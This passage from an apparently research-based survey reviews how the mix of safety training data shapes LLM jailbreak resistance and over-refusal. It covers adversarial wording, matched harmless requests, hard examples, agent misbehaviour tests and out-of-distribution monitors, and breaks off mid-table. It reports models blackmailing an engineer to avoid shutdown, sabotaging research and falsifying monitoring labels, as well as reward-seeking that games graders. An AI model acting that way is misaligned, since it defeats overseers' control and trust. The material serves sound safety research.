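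More safety data didn't always make the models safer. A small share of examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced the attack success rate, but a larger share sometimes raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the models overfitted to those, though they didn't test this explanation separately. The models became less safe as the share of examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, grew.

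Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general instructions from 10% to 60% when teaching a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as the share rose, and the curve bent at 40–50%. Adding refusals without changing the amount of general data nearly doubled over-refusal. Each point on the curve comes from only 34 test requests, so a single request moves it by about three percentage points, and the exact position of the bend is doubtful.

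General instructions made up 40–50% of the Portuguese model's safety training data, compared with 95% or more in Bianchi and colleagues' best mixtures, but the Portuguese model had already trained on 291,223 instructions. The proportions in the last stage of training don't account for what a model learned earlier, so a ratio that works well for one model may work badly for another.

### Harmfulness crossed with wording

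A single ratio also doesn't show differences within the harmful and harmless examples. A *factorial design* includes every combination of two or more factors. For safety data, one factor is whether a request is harmful, and the other is whether its wording is plain or adversarial. Adversarial wording uses role play, invented permissions or other tricks to get past a model's refusals. The two factors produce four cells.

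*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used this design for WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 requests with replies. Even its plain harmless requests resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, such as one asking how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. Ordinary requests, such as one for a lentil soup recipe, come from separate general data.

Natural traffic contains very few adversarial requests, whether harmful or harmless. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, researchers searched two large chat logs and found about 16,850 adversarial harmful requests. Fewer than 8,000 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations, which is less than 1%. The true share is higher, because the search kept only conversations with a single exchange and only prompts that had drawn a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. The paper gives no count of harmless requests that look like attacks,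 but most users have little reason to write them. To produce more examples of both kinds, the researchers had language models apply tricks from the real logs to plain requests.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and 50,000 examples from each cell. They trained other versions without some of the cells. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with and the percentage of harmless ones it refused.

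| Cells in the safety data | Plain harmful, complied | Adversarial harmful, complied | Plain harmless, refused | Adversarial harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Both plain cells | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |
| Both adversarial cells | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Both harmful cells | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
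| All four cells | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |

Adversarial harmless examples make the largest difference to over-refusal. Models trained on adversarial wording only in harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless requests that used it. Adding harmless examples with the same kind of wording reduced this to under 3%, while compliance with adversarial harmful requests rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. Adversarial harmful data therefore causes severe over-refusal only when its harmless counterpart is missing. A developer who varied only the total share of harmful data would probably not discover this.

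The adversarial test requests came from the same generator as the training data, which makes the test easier. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by people, attacks succeeded 66% of the time without safety data, 37% with both kinds of harmful example, and 14% when both kinds of harmless example were added. So the harmless examples also seem to have made the model safer against unfamiliar attacks, perhaps because it had to learn to recognize the actual request despite the adversarial wording.

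These results are hard to reconcile with a simple limit on the amount of safety data. Safety examples made up 40% of the full mixture, yet refusals of plain harmless requests rose only from 8.4% to 8.8%. Even the models trained without harmless lookalikes refused only about 10% of these requests, far fewer than Bianchi and colleagues' model did with 9% safety data. However, the tests and models differ, and training on 300,000 general instructions may prevent needless refusals better than training on Bianchi and colleagues' 20,000.

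The experiment supports including all four cells, but it doesn't show that they should be the same size, because it only tested whether each cell was present or absent. The table covers seven of the 16 possible combinations. The experiment also reveals a gap in the running example's uniform set, since none of its four regions contains harmless requests with adversarial wording. A model trained on the set's 2,500 disguised burglary requests could easily learn to refuse every request for help with a novel.

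### How closely should the harmless requests match?

Xue and colleagues used the 248 cleaned-up training requests as harmless examples, which matched the harmful data much more closely. For comparison, they trained the same models with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, the collection that Bianchi and colleagues had used. The table shows the results, as percentages, for a version of Llama 3 without safety training.

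| Test | Before fine-tuning | With general instructions | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat requests, refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems, refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but alarming requests, refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests, complied | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched requests worked much better even with about one-ninetieth of the data, although the model still refused more than it had before fine-tuning. The requests had to match closely. When Xue and colleagues used rewrites that could drop one detail from each matched request, refusals of general chat requests rose from 21% to 55%, almost as high as with Alpaca.

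The maths result probably exaggerates the advantage of the matched data. Bianchi and colleagues' models learned from 20,000 Alpaca instructions and still answered general requests, so Alpaca alone is unlikely to explain why this model refused 96% of maths problems. The training procedure may have given the harmful examples too much influence. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead, the model refused no maths problems with either dataset. It still refused 98% of the harmless but alarming requests with Alpaca, and 57% with the matched data. That difference seems more reliable, but it came with a larger loss of safety: compliance with harmful requests rose from 8% to 25%.

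### Equal numbers and harder requests

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested a fine-tuning mix of equal numbers of harmful and harmless adversarial requests on two Llama 3 models that already had safety training. To measure how hard each harmful request was for a model, they generated 64 replies to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had three classifiers vote on whether each reply was harmful. They kept the requests that produced both safe and harmful replies, about 2,400 for each model, and trained the model to copy one of its own safe replies to each request.

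The models trained on either the hardest half of these requests or a random half. In the mixed versions, harmful requests alternated with harmless, adversarial-style requests that the model had answered itself. The table shows percentage results on held-out adversarial requests from WildJailbreak.

| Training data | 8B model: attacks succeeded | 8B model: harmless refused | 3B model: attacks succeeded | 3B model: harmless refused |
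|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Mixing in harmless requests greatly reduced over-refusal, but much of it remained even with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The same ratio can give very different results. The full mixture in *WildTeaming at Scale* also had equal numbers of harmful and harmless adversarial requests from the same dataset, and the model trained on it refused only 1.6% of the harmless ones. That mixture had 50,000 examples of each kind instead of about 1,200, as well as 300,000 general instructions, and the model started without any safety training.

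Some of the extra refusals came from fine-tuning itself. A control version of the larger model, fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, refused 30.5% of the adversarial harmless requests. The random mixed version refused no more of them than the control did, but on a second set of adversarial harmless requests it refused 40%, compared with 24% for the control.

In the mixed data, training on the hardest half produced safer models than training on the random half, but also more over-refusal. For the larger model, it prevented 2.8 harmful replies per 100 adversarial harmful requests and added 19 refusals per 100 adversarial harmless ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common in use, this is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is at least seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If harmless requests are ten times as common, a harmful reply has to be about 70 times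 as bad. The right choice of training data therefore depends on the proportions of harmful and harmless requests in deployment, even though the training data shouldn't copy those proportions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training on hard requests, meaning harmful ones a model had answered unsafely, improves safety more than training on harmful requests it already refused. On all three models they tested, fewer attacks succeeded after training on the hard requests. They gave every request the same one-sentence refusal, so the difference must come from the requests. The test didn't measure over-refusal.

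Hard requests can also disappear from a dataset by accident. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own refusals and discarded any response that wasn't a refusal. Allowing only one attempt per request lost 8,009 requests, almost 20% of the total, and these may well have been the most useful ones to train the model on. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 79 requests.

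### Pairs on opposite sides of the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Training it on about 40,000 harmful political requests paired with refusals raised its refusal rate for such requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test with no special connection to politics, from 2% to 74%.

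To teach a model the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, researchers generated pairs of requests about the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%.

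This did not require equal shares. In another of their mixtures, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 53% to 5% when the paired examples made up 10% of the data and harmful requests made up 80%. The same change reduced these refusals from 82% to 29% in a DeepSeek model.

The comparison has two complications. López-Ávila and colleagues made the same number of passes through each mixture, so the one with pairs, which had more examples, got about 11% more training. The model also learned to copy the refusals, but for harmless requests it learned only to keep its predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning, so a harmless example may have more or less influence than its share of the data suggests. Neither complication seems large enough to explain such a big reduction.

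The benefit of adding the political pairs to the 80% mixture did not carry over to XSTest, where the Qwen model's refusal rate stayed at 13.2%. We would expect this if the boundary has many parts and training on examples near one part has little effect on the others.

Training on political refusals alone cut the model's unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to almost none, but largely because the model refused so much. Adding general harmless examples fixed the over-refusal but also removed most of this apparent safety benefit. Models trained on several of these mixtures gave unsafe replies 18% to 21% of the time.

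### The quality of the answers

In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues kept the harmless requests almost unchanged but replaced the answers, which came from an outside dataset, with replies from Qwen3-8B itself, after checking that these weren't refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15% to 5% in one mixture and from 25% to 4% in another, while unsafe replies rose modestly. Changing the random seed alone could move XSTest results by up to eight percentage points, so the second reduction is stronger evidence. Checking the answers to the political pairs didn't clearly improve results further, which suggests that the source of the replies mattered more than the checking.

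The answers paired with harmful requests in the training data can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues mixed one safety example into every 100 task examples, or about 72 for the maths task. After training on maths alone, Llama 3 complied with 31% of harmful requests. Adding random examples from Aegis lowered this to 5%, but adding the same share of random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 68%. Some supposedly safe replies in BeaverTails are unsafe, including one that helps a user who wants to slip an insect into someone's food.

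A developer can avoid such examples by selecting data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the model's internal representations to place replies on a scale from compliance to refusal. It then selects examples whose reference answer is much closer to refusal than the model's own reply. This favours clear reference answers and requests the model handles badly. Across seven tasks, Llama 3 complied with an average of 20% of harmful requests without safety data, 59% with random BeaverTails examples and 14% with selected ones. Part of this gain came from selecting only refusals of harmful requests, a restriction not applied to the random sample.

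In another test, Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 6.7% after fine-tuning on 100 BeaverTails examples chosen only for the clarity of their refusals. The rate fell to 3.2% when the examples were chosen using the model's own replies as well. Good answers and hard requests therefore each seem to help.

Fine-tuning a model on safety answers it has rewritten in its own words can work better or worse than using the originals. Rewriting lowered the attack success rate on all three models when the originals came from BeaverTails but raised it on all three when they came from Aegis. For Llama 3, the average fell from 59% to 21.5% with BeaverTails and rose from 7.5% to 12% with Aegis. Rewriting seems to improve bad answers but weaken good ones.

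### The same size and share with different examples

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a test of how much the ratio of harmful to harmless examples matters. Their dataset has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that resemble them. To choose the requests, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as one for financial fraud. At each step, they added the request that covered the most new safety-related features per word. Dividing by length keeps long jailbreak prompts from dominating the selection. The method resembles a space-filling design, with features in place of distances.

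A language model then rewrote the selected harmless requests until a safety classifier flagged them as unsafe or controversial but the language model still labeled them harmless. This deliberately places the requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. The same language model also wrote the answers.

WildJailbreak is also about half harmful, so a random sample of 2,400 of its examples has the same size and almost the same ratio. The table shows average results, as percentages, over six tests of harmful requests and five of harmless ones.

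| Training data | Llama 3.1: harmful complied | Llama 3.1: harmless refused | Qwen 3.5: harmful complied | Qwen 3.5: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| WildJailbreak sample, 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| All of WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| Harmful requests only, 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |

The large differences between the first two rows must come from the requests, the answers or both, because the ratio can't explain them. Li and colleagues also tried a version that chose the safety features by asking a language model which were relevant. It was about as safe, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 28% to 39% on Llama and from 16% to 19% on Qwen, so the choice of requests matters on its own.

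The averages combine tests with very different results. Llama refused 35% of the harmless requests in XSTest after training on Li and colleagues' data, but only 6% after training on the full WildJailbreak dataset. On FalseReject, which has longer and more elaborate harmless requests, it refused 11% and 49%, respectively. WildJailbreak's plain harmless requests follow the categories in XSTest, and Li and colleagues based their rewriting method on the one used to create FalseReject. Each dataset did well on the kind of lookalike it was built to resemble, so the better choice for a developer depends on which kind its users send.

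## Does training on more kinds of situation make safe behaviour carry over?

Training a model on one kind of lookalike request may do little to improve its behaviour on another, so a developer might try to cover as many kinds of situation as possible. They could add more categories of harm, more languages, or tasks in which the model takes actions as well as chatting. In most of the experiments below, this variety made models somewhat safer on new cases, but better replies in the training data made a bigger difference.

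### Spreading examples over categories of harm

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the best small set of safety examples to add when fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a collection that Bianchi and colleagues built. Every reply in that collection is meant to be safe. Some replies refuse harmful requests, while others respond to harmful requests in a harmless way, answer harmless requests, or needlessly refuse harmless requests.

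Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, takes equal numbers of examples from each category of harm and uses only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows these two choices separately. Scores run from 0 to 4, and higher scores mean more harmful replies. The model scored 2.37 without any safety examples.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal shares per category | Equal shares, refusals only |
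|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On a second test of harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques, equal shares lowered the attack success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points over the seven sample sizes. Keeping only refusals lowered it by another 2.0 points. The number of examples had a much larger effect. With random samples, the rate fell from 51% at 50 examples to 14% at 250.

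An even spread should help most in small samples, because a random sample can miss a rare category. A category that makes up 1% of the pool is absent from 22% of random samples of 150, but from almost no samples of 1,000. The effect of response type is harder to interpret, because keeping only refusals also removes the harmless requests. The table also has no column for refusals chosen at random. However, in a preliminary test with 50 random examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests worked best, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on an even spread.

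Pham and colleagues highlight a 41% reduction in harmfulness, from a score of 2.37 to 1.39. It comes from adding 100 examples with a variant that picks the refusals most similar to known examples of each category. The same variant scored 1.44 with 150 examples, and there is only one result for each size, so the 41% is probably partly due to luck. They also say the added data is 0.05% of the training set, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%.

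The first two columns are close to a comparison of uniform coverage and natural proportions at equal dataset size, and uniform coverage does slightly better. But the random samples take their proportions from red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke harmful replies, rather than from ordinary users. The harm test also uses the same categories that were used to select the training data, which favours an even spread. A more direct test would train one model on equal shares of each category and another on the shares found in real traffic, then measure both on real traffic.

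### Imitating the data that made the model safe

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could mix in the data that originally made the model safe, but developers rarely publish that data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) creates an imitation by prompting the model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. The imitation is meant to be representative of the model's earlier training data, which need not resemble its deployment traffic.

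They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let $p$ be the distribution of requests in the original data and $q$ the distribution of replies to each request, with hats for the imitation. Then

$$D(pq\,\|\,\hat p\hat q)=D(p\,\|\,\hat p)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,D\big(q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\hat q(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is large if the imitation covers the wrong requests, and the second is large if its replies differ from the original ones. Fang and colleagues argue that the second term is negligible because the model has already learned to give the original replies. The table suggests that this is roughly right for OLMo 2 but not for Llama 3. It shows the percentage of harmful replies after fine-tuning, averaged over four safety tests and five tasks such as school maths. Safety examples made up 10% of the training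 data.

| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 |
| Original data | 0.60 | Not public |
| Imitation as generated | 0.55 | 5.91 |
| Filtered, unsafe replies removed | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Filtered, unsafe replies rewritten | 0.50 | 0.58 |

For OLMo 2, the imitation worked about as well as the original data, but the model was already so safe that it had little room to improve. For Llama 3, the imitation alone did almost nothing. Some of the model's replies to the generated requests were unsafe, including an offer to help describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel. Nearly all of the improvement came from replacing such replies with safe ones.

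The final version also stops mirroring the original proportions. Requests with unsafe replies made up less than 10% of the generated data, and Fang and colleagues raised them to half of the safety examples wherever there were enough. Because they introduced the rewriting and the larger share at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed. The result fits the evidence on hard requests from Gupta and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues that a model gains most from examples it would otherwise get wrong.

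### Safety data that resembles later training

One way to keep a model safe is to imitate old safety data during fine-tuning. Another is to choose the original safety data so that its effect lasts. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts longer when the safety data is unlike the data used for later fine-tuning.

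The researchers trained base versions of Llama 2 on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. In one version, they chose the safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of a later fine-tuning dataset, and in another they chose the least similar. They then fine-tuned each model on that later dataset. They did this with four datasets. Two were ordinary, one with general instructions and one with summaries of chat messages. The other two were small and known to damage safety.

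In 15 of 16 comparisons, the model whose safety data was least similar to the later training data gave fewer harmful replies after that training than the model whose safety data was most similar. The average difference over all 16 was about 5 percentage points. For example, after learning to summarize messages, the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 70% of the time with the least similar 5,000 safety examples and 80% with the most similar. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar datasets activate the same parts of the network, so the later training overwrites what the safety training taught.

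Only part of the difference clearly reflects how well the safety training survives later fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, the larger model was already 5 to 6 points safer on average when trained on the dissimilar data. The 7-billion-parameter model is a cleaner test because its two versions started within half a point of each other. They ended 2.6 points apart on average. The least similar examples were also more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dissimilarity from the effect of variety.

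Training on all 7,774 available examples produced a safer model than training on only the 5,000 least similar ones in seven of eight cases, so a developer shouldn't discard the similar examples. The finding about similarity is more relevant to a developer choosing which new examples to pay for. If customers will later fine-tune the model on their own tasks, the effects of safety data that closely resembles those tasks may be the least likely to last.

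### When a chat model becomes an agent

The datasets so far consist of requests and written replies. An agent also uses tools, such as email or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. In an early case study, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces and left them no ethical way to reach their goals. The models consistently chose causing harm over failing. In one scenario, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

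Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace much of this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in the safety data. Almost all of the training meant to make the models harmless used chats without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as expected if the safety training had become attached to the Claude character.

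The simplest way to fill the gap was to train on agent scenarios much like those in the tests. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, safe action, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, safe action with ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | 3% |
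| The same with 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats advising a user on an ethical dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same chats without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on many examples of almost exactly the right situations did surprisingly little when the examples showed only the right action. It worked much better when the replies also explained why the action was right. Kutasov and colleagues got such replies by adding instructions about values such as honesty and transparency when the model wrote the examples, then removing the instructions before training.

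The advice chats are further from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. But the unfamiliar setting was not enough by itself. In the last step of producing these chats, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%. The problem seems to have come from a gap in the kinds of situation covered, but well-reasoned chat data could fix most of it without any agent tasks.

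Training on scenarios close to the tests also made the tests less useful for finding problems, because it lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the model's results on a broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

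Kutasov and colleagues tested breadth more directly in a separate experiment. They took reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat. They left the request unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied system prompts (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). Adding these tasks to the training mix made the model improve faster on the agent tests. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, but the results section calls the improvement "small but significant", which seems the safer description.

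In another set of tests, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Explanations can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models on one of two written accounts of what an AI should value and why, then gave them all the same examples of cheese preferences. The models later expressed different preferences about subjects such as art and transport, each consistent with the account it had learned. The same examples can fit more than one principle, so the proportions of a dataset can't fully determine how a model will behave outside it.

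Agents still misbehave in simulations. In four case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026, frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and the case studies don't measure how often such failures occur in real work.

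### Which situations should a developer add?

One argument for broad data is that narrow data leaves most of a model's behaviour unsupervised. *Narrow finetuning is different* points out that behaviour outside the training distribution doesn't affect the loss, so training does nothing to stop it from becoming strange. The essay also warns that models trained on narrow data tend to bring up the subject of that data where it doesn't belong, and that what they learn may be more fragile. These concerns also apply to the experiments above, so results from adding a few hundred examples to a small model may not hold for a company that trains on a very broad mixture.

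Breadth also helps a model learn the intended rule instead of an accidental one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around during training would have separated the two rules. For a safety constraint, developers can vary both the decision itself, such as whether to delete a file or evade oversight, and details that should make no difference, such as names, languages, document formats and available tools.

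Sceptics reply that nobody knows which features of a situation affect a language model's behaviour. We can list the ones that seem important to us, but the model may rely on others, such as the AI's name, which few people would have thought to vary. Sceptics also argue that the space of possible situations is too large to cover.

The objection about size is weaker if safe behaviour depends mostly on one or two features at a time. Suppose a developer varies ten yes-or-no features independently, such as whether the model has tools and whether the user writes in English. There are 1,024 combinations, so a set of 10,000 examples contains only about ten of each. But each feature is present in about 5,000 examples, and each pair of features in about 2,500. Adding ten more features raises the number of combinations above a million but leaves those two figures unchanged. If safe behaviour depends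 on a particular combination of many features, though, the data will probably not contain that combination, and an attacker may look for one like it.

The objection about unknown dimensions is harder to answer, because varying the features on a list does nothing for a feature that isn't on it. One way around this, as in the advice chats, is to teach the model the reason for a rule, which it may then apply in settings nobody thought to include. Developers could also accept that the training data will have gaps and watch for situations that fall into them.

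### Noticing what the data left out

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the second idea in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They studied monitors, which are separate models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. Failures that an existing monitor has never seen are hard to find, so they trained their own on a restricted dataset that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, lying about whether a tool had worked, secretly using tools, writing insecure code, and extreme flattery. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

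The training set had about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, but the monitors often failed on the new kinds of failure. With a threshold that produced few false alarms on familiar safe conversations, they caught an average of 39%. Feng and colleagues then added detectors that look for unfamiliar conversations, whether or not they seem harmful. One measures how surprising the text is to a language model. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which in its standard form is

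$$m(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $z$ is the model's internal representation of the conversation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations in the training data. A conversation is far away if it differs from the average in a direction in which the training data hardly varies. This is closely related to the prediction variance in experimental design. For a linear model with an intercept and the features $z$, the quantity $d(x)$ equals $1+m(z)^2$, so the detector flags the cases about which such a model would be least certain.

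Combining the monitor with both detectors raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than the researchers got from a monitor with 20 times as many parameters. The combination still missed more than half of the failures, so detecting unfamiliar cases is a useful addition to broad training data but doesn't replace it.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar conversations can flag harmless ones, and MOOD includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure these false alarms. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such cases to the training data so that they become familiar. But if only safe conversations are added, harmful conversations in Swahili would also look more familiar, and the monitor might learn to associate the language with safety. The WildJailbreak models had the reverse problem when all their adversarial examples were harmful. A developer who adds a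 language should therefore include both harmful and harmless examples in it.

### Could variety teach the wrong lesson?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the developer intended. A model might learn a separate skill for each kind of task, or it might learn reward-seeking: working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which traits training makes more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

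An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run has 2,000 steps. In each environment, a local habit earns high rewards and becomes 1% more common with every step of training there. Reward-seeking is less effective but works everywhere, so it becomes 0.5% more common with every step of the whole run. It starts out 1,000 times rarer than each local habit. If the run uses a single environment, the local habit ends up about 20 million times as common as reward-seeking. If the run splits its steps evenly among ten environments, each local habit grows for 200 steps, and reward-seeking ends up about three times as common as any of them.

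*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to take over, but with enough variety it can take over even from a very low starting rate. The essay presents this as a hypothesis about real models.

The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Neither experiment tests variety directly, because both compare earlier and later stages of training. Testing the prediction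 would require comparing narrow and varied training of the same length.

The same arithmetic would also favour a good strategy that works everywhere, such as honesty. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios. Their version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B improved on these traits in subjects absent from the training data, and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models. The researchers attribute this mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

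The graders probably determine whether variety spreads honesty or reward-seeking. If honest behaviour scores best in every environment, adding environments should reinforce it. But if some graders can be fooled, a model that seeks reward will outscore an honest one in those environments, and adding more of them will increase its advantage. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their broader safety data would stop a model from learning to exploit such flaws. Developers therefore have to check the grading in each new kind of task, which limits how quickly the training set can safely grow.

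## What can only data from deployment provide?

Records of real use show how often each kind of situation occurs, how people word their requests, and which failures a developer's list of situations leaves out. The developer can't get this information from the list itself. This is a strong reason to mirror deployment, especially in the data developers use to set a safety system's thresholds and to test it.

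### How real users word their requests

Some of the earliest evidence comes from moderation models, which label text as harmful or harmless. In 2023, most of their training text came from social media. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang et al., 2023) collected 10,166 prompts from a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna and found that 7.1% were toxic. People on social media usually state their views outright, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so the harm in their prompts is often implicit. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 12% of the toxic prompts, and another tool, Perspective API, caught 3%.

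Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on the Vicuna prompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic prompts that are caught. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Flags that were right | Toxic prompts caught | F1 | Jailbreak prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse, the best outside dataset | 60 | 47 | 52 | 32 |
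| Six outside datasets combined | 50 | 37 | 43 | 5 |
| Vicuna prompts | 76 | 69 | 72 | 84 |

ConvAbuse consists of abuse in conversations with earlier AI systems, so it was probably the closest match to chatbot traffic. Combining it with five other datasets gave a worse result than using it alone, which suggests that a broad range of text can't replace text that resembles the traffic. The comparison favours the real prompts, though, because their training and test halves came from the same chatbot in the same two weeks.

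Newer moderation models vary widely on this test. *Exstill* (2026), which introduces two models of its own, reports F1 scores of 51 for Llama Guard 4, 74 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 83 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Some of the errors reflect different definitions of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that the Vicuna data labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, which causes disagreements over jailbreak attempts that the chatbot refused.

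Success on public tests also doesn't guarantee success on a particular service. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test built around the detailed moderation categories of the gaming platform Roblox, on which some models that did well on public tests had F1 scores below 30%. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues also found that existing detectors that read a model's internal activity performed badly when inputs went from short to long. A new design helped, but the detectors also needed training on varied data to generalize broadly.

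### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a filter screens for one kind of harm that appears in 0.1% of requests. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | A million real requests | A balanced test of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
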